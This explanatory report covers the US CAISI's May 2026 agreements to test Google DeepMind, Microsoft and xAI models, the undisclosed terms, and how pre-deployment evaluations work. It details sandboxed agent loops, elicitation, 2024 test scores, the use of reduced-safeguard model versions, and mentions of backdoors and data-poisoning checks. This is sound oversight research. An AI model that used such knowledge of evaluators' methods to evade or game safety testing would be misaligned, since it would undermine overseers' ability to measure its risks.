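# The May 2026 CAISI agreements to test AI models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

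## CAISI and how the agreements came about

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's testing centre for artificial intelligence. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to test their models before and after public release. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Much of NIST's AI output is voluntary guidance for companies, such as its AI Risk Management Framework, but CAISI also tests models itself. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a hearing paper by House Science Committee staff, describes CAISI as a hub of technical expertise that evaluates the most advanced American and foreign models.

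The centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

### Models, safeguards and tests

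A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Companies sell access to these models through chatbots and programming tools, and add safeguards to stop them from giving harmful help. The safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests and using filters to check what users type and what the model sends back.

An evaluation is a structured test in which testers give a model questions or tasks, record what it does and score the results. A model may refuse a task that it is able to do, such as writing an attack program. Testers who want to measure the underlying ability therefore often use a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model in which the developer has weakened or removed some or all of the safeguards.

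In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers get the model before its release, while the developer can still change it or hold it back. Post-deployment assessment covers the model, or a product built on it, once the public is using it. This later testing is still useful because developers keep updating their models and connecting them to new tools, and users find ways around safeguards that worked in the laboratory.

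CAISI's request to test a model does not oblige a company to provide it, so CAISI and the company put in writing how they intend to cooperate. They usually use a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a statement of intent that generally creates no legally enforceable duties.

### The AI Safety Institute and the 2024 memoranda

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, during the British government's AI Safety Summit. NIST (2023) presented the institute as part of its response to Biden's new executive order on AI. The institute's first brief went beyond standards for testing models and ways of reducing risk to include the authentication of AI-generated content, algorithmic discrimination and privacy protection, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).

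On 29 August 2024 the institute announced separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST called the first agreements of their kind between the US government and industry. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" from the company before and after their public release. The parties would also research together how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, working closely with the UK AI Safety Institute.

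NIST did not explain what made a new model "major", how long before release the institute would get it, or what would happen if the testers found something alarming. It mentioned "a range of risk areas" but did not name any. It said the evaluations would build on Biden's executive order and on voluntary commitments that leading developers had already made to his administration. The Associated Press reported, in a story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that under those commitments the companies had agreed to share details of their models with the new institute.

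Trump repealed the Biden order within hours of taking office in January 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) noted that the repeal also ended a requirement for companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government. The institute, which the order had created, survived the repeal, but its future was unclear for some months. The administration left it out of the AI summit in Paris early that year. At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) cited two sources who said the institute would be renamed. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the institute kept largely the same responsibilities.

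### The mandate of June 2025

The name that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 was a different one, and the word "safety" had gone from it. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and he promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Read alone, that could pass for the end of government testing. The tasks listed beneath it point the other way. Lutnick made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems, and gave it six jobs:

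- Develop guidelines and best practices, with other parts of NIST, for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with private AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may put national security at risk. The focus is to be on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
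- Lead assessments of what American and adversary AI systems can do, how far foreign systems have spread, and how the international competition in AI stands.
- Lead assessments of the security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" that may come with the use of adversaries' AI systems, including backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present) and other covert, malicious behaviour.
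- Coordinate with other agencies in developing evaluation methods and carrying out evaluations. The department named the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the intelligence community.
- Represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory towards US dominance of international AI standards.

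The centre has since been renamed, but its mandate is the same. NIST's page for it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six jobs in almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The second job is the basis for the May 2026 agreements, and its wording sets their limits. The agreements are to be voluntary. The Commerce Department did not define "demonstrable risks", but its three examples all concern harm that people might do with a model's help. Testers can look for such help directly by giving a model a task and seeing how far it gets. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but the list omits discrimination, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content, which were all part of the 2023 brief.

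The Commerce Department's only explicit instruction to look for backdoors concerns adversaries' systems. Elsewhere in the same statement, the department wrote that it would identify vulnerabilities and threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", so nothing bars CAISI from looking for hidden behaviour in American models too.

CAISI's agreements with "evaluators" are separate from its agreements with developers. One of these, dating from February 2025, is a joint research and development agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. Its first product was a set of chemistry test questions, which Scale published in October 2026. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government had chosen the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

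Opinions differed in June 2025 on how much had changed. Broadband Breakfast saw a turn towards national security and deregulation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", in a response that MacKenzie published as *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The text supports both readings. The centre kept its place in NIST, its voluntary agreements and its testing of frontier models, but it was to test for a narrower range of harms, and much of the list concerned rivalry with other countries.

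### The AI Action Plan and the renegotiated memoranda

Seven weeks later, on 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which consists mostly of recommended actions for federal agencies. The plan argues for testing American models on the grounds that American companies are ahead, so the risks in their models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have, according to the full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents. By that argument, testing an unreleased American model can help show whether it is fit for release and also give the government early notice of what other states may be able to do.

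The White House instructed CAISI to lead the evaluation of frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with agencies that have the relevant expertise. It listed cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, a longer list than the cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons Lutnick had named. CAISI is also to lead the search for vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, especially where American infrastructure and businesses use them. It is to build and maintain a set of security-related evaluations with national security agencies and research institutions. Federal agencies, including CAISI, are to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers.

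The plan scatters many smaller jobs over its other chapters. CAISI is to:

- study whether Chinese frontier models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publish the results where appropriate;
- help federal agencies to run evaluations of their own, and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods;
- work with the Defense Department's research agency DARPA on interpretability (understanding how models work inside), on control of AI systems and on their resistance to attack;
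- help American developers to protect their technology from hackers and from insiders;
- contribute to security standards for data centres that handle sensitive government work, and to plans for responding when AI systems fail;
- help to gather and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects.

That is a long list for a small office. It also gives CAISI reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests, because CAISI is meant to help protect them as well as examine them. The plan did not propose to compel developers to submit models, so access would depend on their agreement, as in June.

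Both 2024 memoranda predated these instructions, and CAISI later renegotiated them. The official evidence is one sentence in NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST wrote that the new agreements build on "previously announced partnerships", since renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Action Plan. It did not name the older partners or say when the terms changed. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, identified the partnerships as the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson named the same two companies to Axios for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, and described the arrangements as "ongoing" and as reflecting "updated MOUs".

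If the new versions reflect the Action Plan, CAISI presumably completed them after July 2025. The two announcements give only a hint of how the terms changed. In 2024 NIST wrote of "safety risks" and feedback on safety improvements, while in 2026 it wrote of "national security-related capabilities and risks" and voluntary product improvements. NIST also described the British institute as a close partner in the first announcement but did not mention it in the second.

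### Spring 2026

In the weeks before CAISI announced the three new agreements, Anthropic's model Mythos had alarmed US officials and company executives, who feared what hackers could do with such systems. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. Reuters reported on both and noted that the CAISI statement did not mention Anthropic. A week before that statement, the Pentagon had announced deals with seven other AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks.

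Reports emerged on 4 May that the White House was considering executive action on cybersecurity and some form of government vetting of new models before release. CAISI announced the agreements the next day. Axios called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed ahead of guardrails to beat China.

That seems a fair description of the White House's public position, but it fits CAISI's own work less well. Axios itself noted that the centre had kept testing models after its name changed, had published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and had asked for public comment on the secure use of AI agents. NIST said in its announcement that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. It cannot have done all of that in a few weeks of alarm.

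NIST attributed the agreements to Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, both from the summer of 2025, and did not disclose when the talks with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI began. The timing could suggest that the government was responding to Mythos. The closest NIST came to acknowledging the mood that spring was in the announcement, where CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said the new collaborations would help the centre expand its work "at a critical moment".

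## What the announcement says and what was never published

NIST's announcement of 5 May runs to about 300 words and is the fullest official account of what CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements are unpublished, so much of what outsiders know about the terms comes from the announcement's wording. NIST used "will" only once, to say that CAISI "will conduct pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research", and did not write that a company must or will do anything.

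### The wording of the release

NIST wrote that CAISI's agreements "enable government evaluation of AI models before they are publicly available". "Enable" only means "make possible", so the sentence would be true whether a company sent CAISI every model it built or sent one and then stopped. Some press reports were firmer. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported that the three companies "agreed to give the U.S. government early access" to new models. The agreements may well contain such a promise, since it is hard to see what else a company would be agreeing to, but NIST did not say so. Whether CAISI does what the announcement says it "will" do also depends on the companies, because CAISI cannot test an unreleased model that nobody has given it.

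According to the announcement, the agreements also enable "post-deployment assessment". CAISI has less need of an agreement for this, because it can test a model that is on the market without the developer's help. It has evaluated models from DeepSeek, with which it has announced no agreement. A developer could still supply things ordinary customers do not get, such as a version with reduced safeguards or early notice of an update. NIST did not say whether the agreements cover either of these, or how long after release the assessments would continue.

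NIST said the "targeted research" is meant to assess frontier models better and to advance AI security, but it named no project. Of the three companies, only Microsoft has described any joint research in detail. That research covers methods for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave.

The agreements also "support information-sharing". NIST expected this to lead to "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding "in government" of what AI can do and how the international competition stands. Presumably, CAISI tells a company what its testers found, the company may fix it, and the government learns what the newest models can do. A company that gets a worrying report is apparently free to leave its product as it is, since NIST described the improvements as voluntary. NIST did not use that word anywhere else in the release, even for the agreements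 themselves, although the June 2025 mandate told CAISI to make voluntary agreements.

NIST's phrase "in government" does not limit the information to CAISI or to the agencies that take part in a test. That could matter to a company, because other parts of the government have powers that CAISI lacks. CNN's Gold reported in *'It feels like early COVID'* that in 2026 the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, over concerns that users could get around their safeguards. Anthropic later released the models. Gold did not say whether CAISI's tests played any part in the decision.

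NIST's announcement says that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards". NIST was only then announcing the three new agreements, so this probably describes mostly what OpenAI and Anthropic do, under arrangements that go back to 2024. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, presented the practice as a term of the new agreements, reporting that Google, Microsoft and xAI had "agreed to provide" models with limited or absent guardrails. NIST did not say that, and a company could sign an agreement and supply its models with every safeguard in place without contradicting the release.

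NIST wrote that "evaluators from across government may participate" in the testing, and that they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. NIST did not explain whether a developer can refuse evaluators from a particular agency, or whether the feedback goes to CAISI, the developer or both. It also did not list the agencies, but *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* gives a list that includes the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The same article describes the taskforce as new and as evaluating the models, but neither claim appears in NIST's text.

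The last sentence of the release contains two more terms. The first is that the agreements "support testing in classified environments", meaning computers and premises the government has cleared for secret information. Some tests make little sense anywhere else. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave Gold the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it, which only the government can properly measure. This term seems to conflict with the June 2025 mandate, which covers only "unclassified evaluations". Another agency may lead the classified tests while CAISI arranges access to the model, but NIST did not explain. The public could not read the results of a classified test, and perhaps most of the developer's own engineers could not either.

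The second term is flexibility. NIST said the parties drafted the agreements so that they could "rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". That is sensible, since a document about AI can be out of date within months. It also suggests that the agreements leave much to be settled model by model. If so, even the full texts might not explain how CAISI will test a given model.

### Where the list of risks came from

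NIST named no specific risk in the release. The closest it came was "national security-related capabilities and risks", which could cover almost any defence concern. Press coverage was more specific. Desmarais (2026) reported in Euronews that CAISI would evaluate the models for risks related to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* attributes the same three areas to NIST's account of the tests.

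The three areas come from Lutnick's June 2025 mandate, which gives them as examples of "demonstrable risks". CAISI put the mandate on its home page, and a copy from 20 March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* has the phrase word for word. *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests*, by Rozen and Godoy of Reuters, cited CAISI's website for the phrase on the day of the announcement.

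CAISI will probably test for these three things under the new agreements, since they come from its mandate. This is an inference, and the agreements themselves may list other risks or none.

"Military misuse" has a weaker basis. Insurance Journal reported that US officials were aiming to identify threats "ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse", but it named no official or document. A week later, The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* reported that the original government page had promised a review for cyberattack vulnerabilities and "military-misuse risk". The page had mentioned neither, but it was offline by then, so readers could not easily check.

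Another claim is that CAISI will check the data used to train American models for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material there to make the finished model misbehave. The claim seems to have started with the Reuters factbox, where Rozen and Godoy wrote that the government's scientists want to limit adversaries' opportunities to develop chemical or biological weapons with AI, "or corrupt the data used to train American AI models". That sentence follows one that cites CAISI's website, but it has no attribution of its own. It also describes what the scientists want to prevent, not what the companies agreed to let them test.

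The mandate does not mention training data, and its clause on backdoors covers only adversaries' systems. The closest official wording is in a slide presentation by NIST (2026), dated 27 March, which lists "Protect U.S. AI from adversaries" as one of CAISI's five focus areas. That could include guarding against poisoned data, but it could just as well mean preventing the theft of models, and the presentation predates the three agreements by more than five weeks. No official source links the agreements to tests for corrupted training data. Microsoft's statement mentions tools for detecting "compromised models", but as part of the company's research and without reference to training data.

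### The terms nobody has published

A company that lets outsiders examine an unreleased product would normally want a good many things in writing. NIST disclosed none of the following:

- How long before release CAISI gets a model. In a few days testers can run questions they have already prepared. Several weeks would let them design new tests around the model's particular strengths, and would leave the developer time to act on the results.
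- Which models count. In 2024 the institute was to receive "major new models", but in 2026 NIST wrote only of "AI models". A company might read that as its flagship alone, or as including updates, specialised variants and models that only its own staff use.
- Whether CAISI gets the weights or only remote access. The weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it or retrain it to remove its safeguards. With remote access, testers send their questions to the company's computers. The company keeps control, and may be able to see what the testers ask.
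- How each side protects the other's secrets. The Next Web reported that several federal officials had publicly questioned early government access because foreign spies might target it. CAISI, for its part, would not want its test questions to end up in a company's training data, where they would spoil later tests.
- Who may publish the results, and whether a company can ask for changes or block publication.
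- What happens after a bad result. NIST mentioned voluntary improvements and nothing else, so the public does not know whether a company would have to delay a release or even reply to CAISI in writing.
- How long the agreements last and how a party can leave them.

NIST also did not say whether the three companies signed the same text. They may not have, since Google and Microsoft sell AI inside products they have run for decades, while xAI is a much younger company with a narrower business. NIST called the new documents "agreements" without specifying their legal form. They are probably memoranda of understanding, like those with OpenAI and Anthropic.

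Neither NIST nor any of the five companies appears to have released the documents that could settle these questions, whether in the original 2024 version, the renegotiated version or the version of May 2026. No copy obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, seems to have come out by December 2026 either. The public information about the 2024 memoranda comes from announcements much like the one of 5 May.

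In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that set up a separate voluntary programme for reviewing powerful models before release. Officials finalised its framework in August, but in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not made it public. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the companies' agreements with CAISI to the later, wider programme.

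### What the companies said

The companies could have filled some of these gaps but have filled very few. Google said little publicly, and its responses were slightly inconsistent. *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* (Burg, 2026) reports that Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's vice president for frontier AI global affairs, confirmed the partnership in a LinkedIn post. Google declined to comment for the story in Insurance Journal, but a spokesperson told Rozen and Godoy that Google DeepMind would provide access to its "proprietary models" and data.

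The spokesperson mentioned "data", which NIST had not. This might mean the material Google trains its models on, which would let CAISI look for planted text directly. It might also mean the results of Google's own safety tests, or records of how people use its products. The remark doesn't make clear which. "Proprietary" is a little clearer. It suggests the commercial Gemini models rather than the Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download and which CAISI could therefore test without asking Google.

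xAI gave journalists nothing to work with. It did not respond to Rozen and Godoy, to Insurance Journal or to Burg before they published. The only public account of xAI's agreement is thus the government's, in a text that treats all three companies alike.

Microsoft published by far the fullest statement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. It announced agreements with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, and described the American one as "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models, assess safeguards", and reduce risks to national security and "large-scale public safety". The references to public safety and safeguards go beyond NIST's text. Large-scale public safety is a wider concern than national security, and the statement also mentions criminal misuse of AI and AI-driven cyberattacks. Assessing safeguards, unlike measuring what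 a model can do without them, requires giving testers the model with its protections switched on so that they can try to get past them.

Microsoft did not say that CAISI would get its models before release. It named no model, gave no timetable, and did not mention classified testing or versions with reduced safeguards. It promised to "share what we learn" as the partnerships progress, but did not say with whom or in what form. Microsoft said it wants government testers because they have national security expertise that a company lacks. That would be a good reason to sign even if the agreement required very little of Microsoft.

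OpenAI and Anthropic were not parties to the new deals, but their disclosures give some idea of what access can involve. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote on LinkedIn that the company was working with CAISI to test GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant of its latest model for defensive cybersecurity work. Rozen and Godoy also cited an earlier statement from September, in which Anthropic said it had given CAISI both public and unreleased models, along with detailed documents on their known weaknesses and safety mechanisms. It is unknown whether Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI agreed to anything similar.

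### The page disappears

CAISI took the announcement down on Friday 8 May, about three days after posting it. According to Lawfare, The Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" from the White House. The Post's story, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, was mainly about a dispute within the administration over which agencies should evaluate AI models.

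On Monday 11 May, Rozen's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the link led to the message "Sorry, we cannot find that page". The link later redirected visitors to CAISI's own website. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to Rozen's questions. Two days later, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that both had declined to comment on the record on why the page was gone or whether the programme was continuing.

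After the page disappeared, its first two paragraphs survived in an email bulletin NIST had sent out, and news reports had quoted or paraphrased much of the rest. But the bulletin stops before the most informative part of the announcement, the sentences on reduced safeguards, other agencies and classified testing. The Next Web found that the old link now led to CAISI's website, which had only general information, so those sentences were no longer on official pages.

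No official has publicly given a reason for the deletion. The most specific explanation came months later from Gold, whose sources said the White House had asked for it because the announcement would conflict with an executive order on AI that Trump planned to sign. The timing fits this explanation. In the week of the announcement, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", which needs government approval before sale. Other officials, including the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, quickly played the idea down. A government page about testing models before release was awkward at that moment, even though the testing it described was nothing like drug approval. A White House official told Axios that "any policy announcement will come directly from the President". The official was talking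 about possible executive orders, not the deleted page, but the remark suggests how the White House may have viewed an announcement by a small Commerce Department office.

The explanation still rests on anonymous sources, whose accounts differ in some details. A source told Axios that CAISI's staff had to remove the page "with no explanation", but according to Gold the White House did tell the centre about the planned order. Both can be true if only CAISI's leadership knew the reason, or if the White House gave it only after the page was removed.

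As The Next Web pointed out at the time, deleting a press release does not cancel an agreement between a company and a government agency. It also took the redirect to CAISI's website as a sign that the arrangement was still working, which reads too much into a common way of handling dead links. The refusal to confirm that the programme was continuing is a little more troubling, since doing so would have ended the speculation. But the administration was still arguing over who should test AI models, so it had reasons to say nothing, whatever the state of the agreements.

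Later reporting makes it more likely that the agreements survived. Writing after July 2026, Gold gave CAISI's "existing agreements" as one reason much of the industry wanted it to remain the government's main contact for AI companies. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre was still operating and that its officials had recently started to report informally to a White House office. Neither report confirms that Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI has since handed over a model. CAISI's own silence is weak evidence either way, because according to Gold the White House also told the centre to stop communicating with the public.

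## Testing unreleased models with safeguards reduced or removed

NIST's May 2026 announcement did not explain how CAISI tests an unreleased model. The best public account of the procedure is a pair of long technical reports on models that are now well out of date, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), published the reports with Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, now the AI Security Institute) after the two institutes tested the models together in late 2024. CAISI's tasks have surely become harder since then, but the order of the work has probably not changed much.

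### From access to report

A test starts when the developer gives the testers access to a near-final version of the model. A version from months earlier may lack abilities that the finished model will have, but testing the day before launch leaves no time to fix anything. NIST's summaries of the 2024 tests, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, mention only "a limited period" of access. Across the industry, outside testers get anything from no access before release to more than twenty working days.

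The testers then have to build something around the model. A language model on its own only returns text, so to find out whether it can break into a computer, testers connect it to software that lets it act. In their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe this as a loop:

1. The testers' program sends the model a description of the task, a list of the tools it may use and a record of everything it has done so far.
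2. The model replies, usually with some reasoning followed by the action it wants to take next.
3. The program turns that action into a command and runs it in a sandbox, a virtual computer sealed off from real systems. It adds the result to the record and starts again at the first step.

The loop ends when the model solves the task or runs out of steps. The tools included a command line, Python and, for hacking tasks, a program for taking finished software apart to see how it works.

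The first results from such a set-up tend to reflect the testers' mistakes as much as the model's ability, because an unclear instruction or a faulty tool can make a capable model fail. Much of the effort therefore goes into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. In 2024 the institutes first tried their tests on a separate "development set" of tasks. Staff read the results by hand, looked for anything that had held the model back, and changed the prompts and the virtual computers accordingly before running the full set of tasks.

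The scoring method depended on the task. A program can check whether a model has found a secret code hidden in a target computer. Another AI model graded most written answers, and a person who knew the right answers checked the grading. Experts also watched the models at work and judged their strengths and weaknesses.

Test results depend a good deal on how many attempts the model gets. For tasks where a user can easily tell success from failure, the institutes counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in a fixed number of tries. This is sensible for attacks, because an attacker who fails can try again. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave the model ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking puzzles, and it solved 45% of them at least once. Its average success rate on a single attempt was about 35%. It solved one cryptography puzzle only once in ten tries,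 so a tester who stopped after five could easily have recorded a failure.

Testers also run older models on the same tasks to see what the new model would add to the capabilities already available. If several public models can do something dangerous, holding back one more achieves little.

The last step is to report the findings to the developer. In 2024 the institutes shared theirs with Anthropic and OpenAI before the models came out. They did not publicly recommend whether either company should release its model. Both reports include a disclaimer that the results should not be taken as a sign that a system is "safe or appropriate for release".

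### The joint tests of 2024

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published their findings four weeks later. This was the first time the two had shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). The tests were only loosely joint, because each institute ran its own and they compared findings. The tests covered four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards held.

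OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their findings on 18 December. This time they left out the tests of safeguards. Anthropic confirmed the testing of its model in *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, and OpenAI did the same in its system card for o1. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model about its abilities, risks and testing. OpenAI wrote that the institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model" but did not include their results.

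NIST's summaries give these scores, each beside that of the best older model on the same test:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking puzzles (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
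| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The third row is an average improvement, on a scale where 100% is the most that humans had achieved. The other rows are shares of tasks solved.

In biology, only the American institute published findings. It used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than human experts on most of them. When testers gave it software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, the model beat the experts on questions about such sequences. The result illustrates elicitation, since only the model's tools had changed.

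Neither model looked alarming next to those already on sale. NIST judged that o1 performed about as well overall as the older models, except that it solved three cryptography puzzles no other model had solved. The scores are imprecise, however. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the model under test in the November report and one of the older models used for comparison in the December report, scored 36% on the British apprentice-level tasks in the first and 46% in the second. The December test had only 13 such tasks, so a single task could account for most of the gap, and the testers may also have improved their set-up in between.

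The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its answers correctly. The testers adjusted their prompts, added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, and reran everything, but they still warned that a version "better optimized for tool use" might do better on many of the tests. Those faults may partly explain why o1 scored 50% on software engineering, well below the best older model's 67%.

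This is a general problem with testing before release, because developers keep working on a model until it ships, and often afterwards. The institutes acknowledged that an updated version might give different results. Testers can reduce the problem by rerunning the same tasks on the finished model, and in 2024 the institutes said they planned more extensive tests after release. Those tests help the public later, but the developer has to make launch decisions using results from the earlier version.

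Neither institute claimed to have found the limit of what even the version it tested could do, and UK AISI wrote that it lacked the time to assess "the ceiling of capabilities for o1". Both institutes spent far less on running the models than they would have paid a person to do the same tasks. o1 kept solving more of the hacking puzzles as the testers allowed it more steps, after the other models had more or less levelled off. In mid-2026 UK AISI reported that raising the usual caps on computing power changes how capable an AI agent appears and how hard a task it can solve.

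A low score from a short, cheap test is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless, while a high score is good evidence that it can do the task. Testers can make a low score more informative, though not conclusive, by spending more, trying several designs for the software around the model and stating the limits they set.

### What later system cards reveal about access

CAISI has published little about its tests of unreleased American models since 2024, so the developers' system cards have become an important source. Anthropic made one of the more specific statements in its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote that CAISI, working with other parts of the government, had tested the model "over a one-week window" to see how far it could help biology experts with accurate laboratory protocols and workable ideas in a national security context. Anthropic gave no result in that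 passage. The card's chapter on cyberattacks also has an entry for a CAISI assessment.

A week leaves little time for uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. Organisers have to recruit participants, give them time to work and find experts to grade the results. UK AISI wrote in the o1 report that automated tests are fast but give limited evidence of how real attackers would use a model, and that it hoped to run uplift trials in future.

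CAISI can ease the shortage of time by preparing its tasks before a model arrives, and the developer can start its own tests much earlier, on versions from the middle of training. The agreements also provide for testing after release, when testers have more time. Still, if testers get a surprising result on the fifth day of a one-week test, they have only two days to find out what it means.

Comparable accounts from the three new signatories are hard to find. Google disclosed little well before the May agreement. When Fortune (2025) asked whether the company had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to the American or the British institute, its spokesperson gave a statement that did not answer the question. Google's documents for Gemini 3 mentioned outside testers without naming them, which disappointed Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents at length. Google DeepMind's *Gemini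 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), from the month of the agreement, describes the company's model cards as covering essential information such as known limitations and safety performance, so they would not necessarily name government testers.

xAI published a card for Grok 4.20 in April, a month before its agreement with CAISI. It launched its next major model, Grok 4.5, in July without any card at all, as Park (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. (xAI had by then become part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.) CAISI may have tested that model, but a missing card could hardly have told anyone. Microsoft had said in May that it would share what it learned from the partnership, but it did not promise to do so in system cards.

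### Why refusals spoil a measurement

NIST said in its May announcement that developers provide models with weaker safeguards so that CAISI can "thoroughly evaluate" capabilities and risks.

Suppose a model is able to solve 60 out of 100 hacking tasks, but its safeguards make it refuse nine requests in ten. It attempts only ten of the tasks. If those ten are typical of the whole set, it solves six, and its score is 6%. In general:

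score = share of tasks the model can solve × share of tasks it attempts

Here that is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, or 6%. A much weaker model that can solve only 30% of the tasks, and refuses eight in ten, also scores 6%, so the score doesn't show which model is more capable. If the first developer loosened its safeguards so that the model refused only half the requests, the score would rise from 6% to 30%, although the model would be no better at hacking.

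Testers could leave out the refusals and count only the attempts. In the example, that gives the right answer, six out of ten. But ten tasks are too few for a precise result, because the standard error, a usual measure of uncertainty, is about 15 percentage points with ten tasks and about 5 with a hundred. A more serious problem is that models are more likely to refuse the requests that look most dangerous, and those are the tasks a national security tester most wants to know about.

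Even rare refusals can often keep a model from finishing a long task. If a model has a 5% chance of refusing at each step of a 30-step task, it will finish without refusing only about one time in five. A version with reduced safeguards largely removes these problems. Developers make such versions for their own use anyway. While training Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic tested several "helpful-only" copies that had no safeguards or other training against harmful answers.

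Testers do not always need a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. They can read the transcripts and count the refusals to check whether the scores reflect what the model can do. Anthropic did this in its own hacking tests of Opus 4.6 and found that refusals had not lowered the scores.

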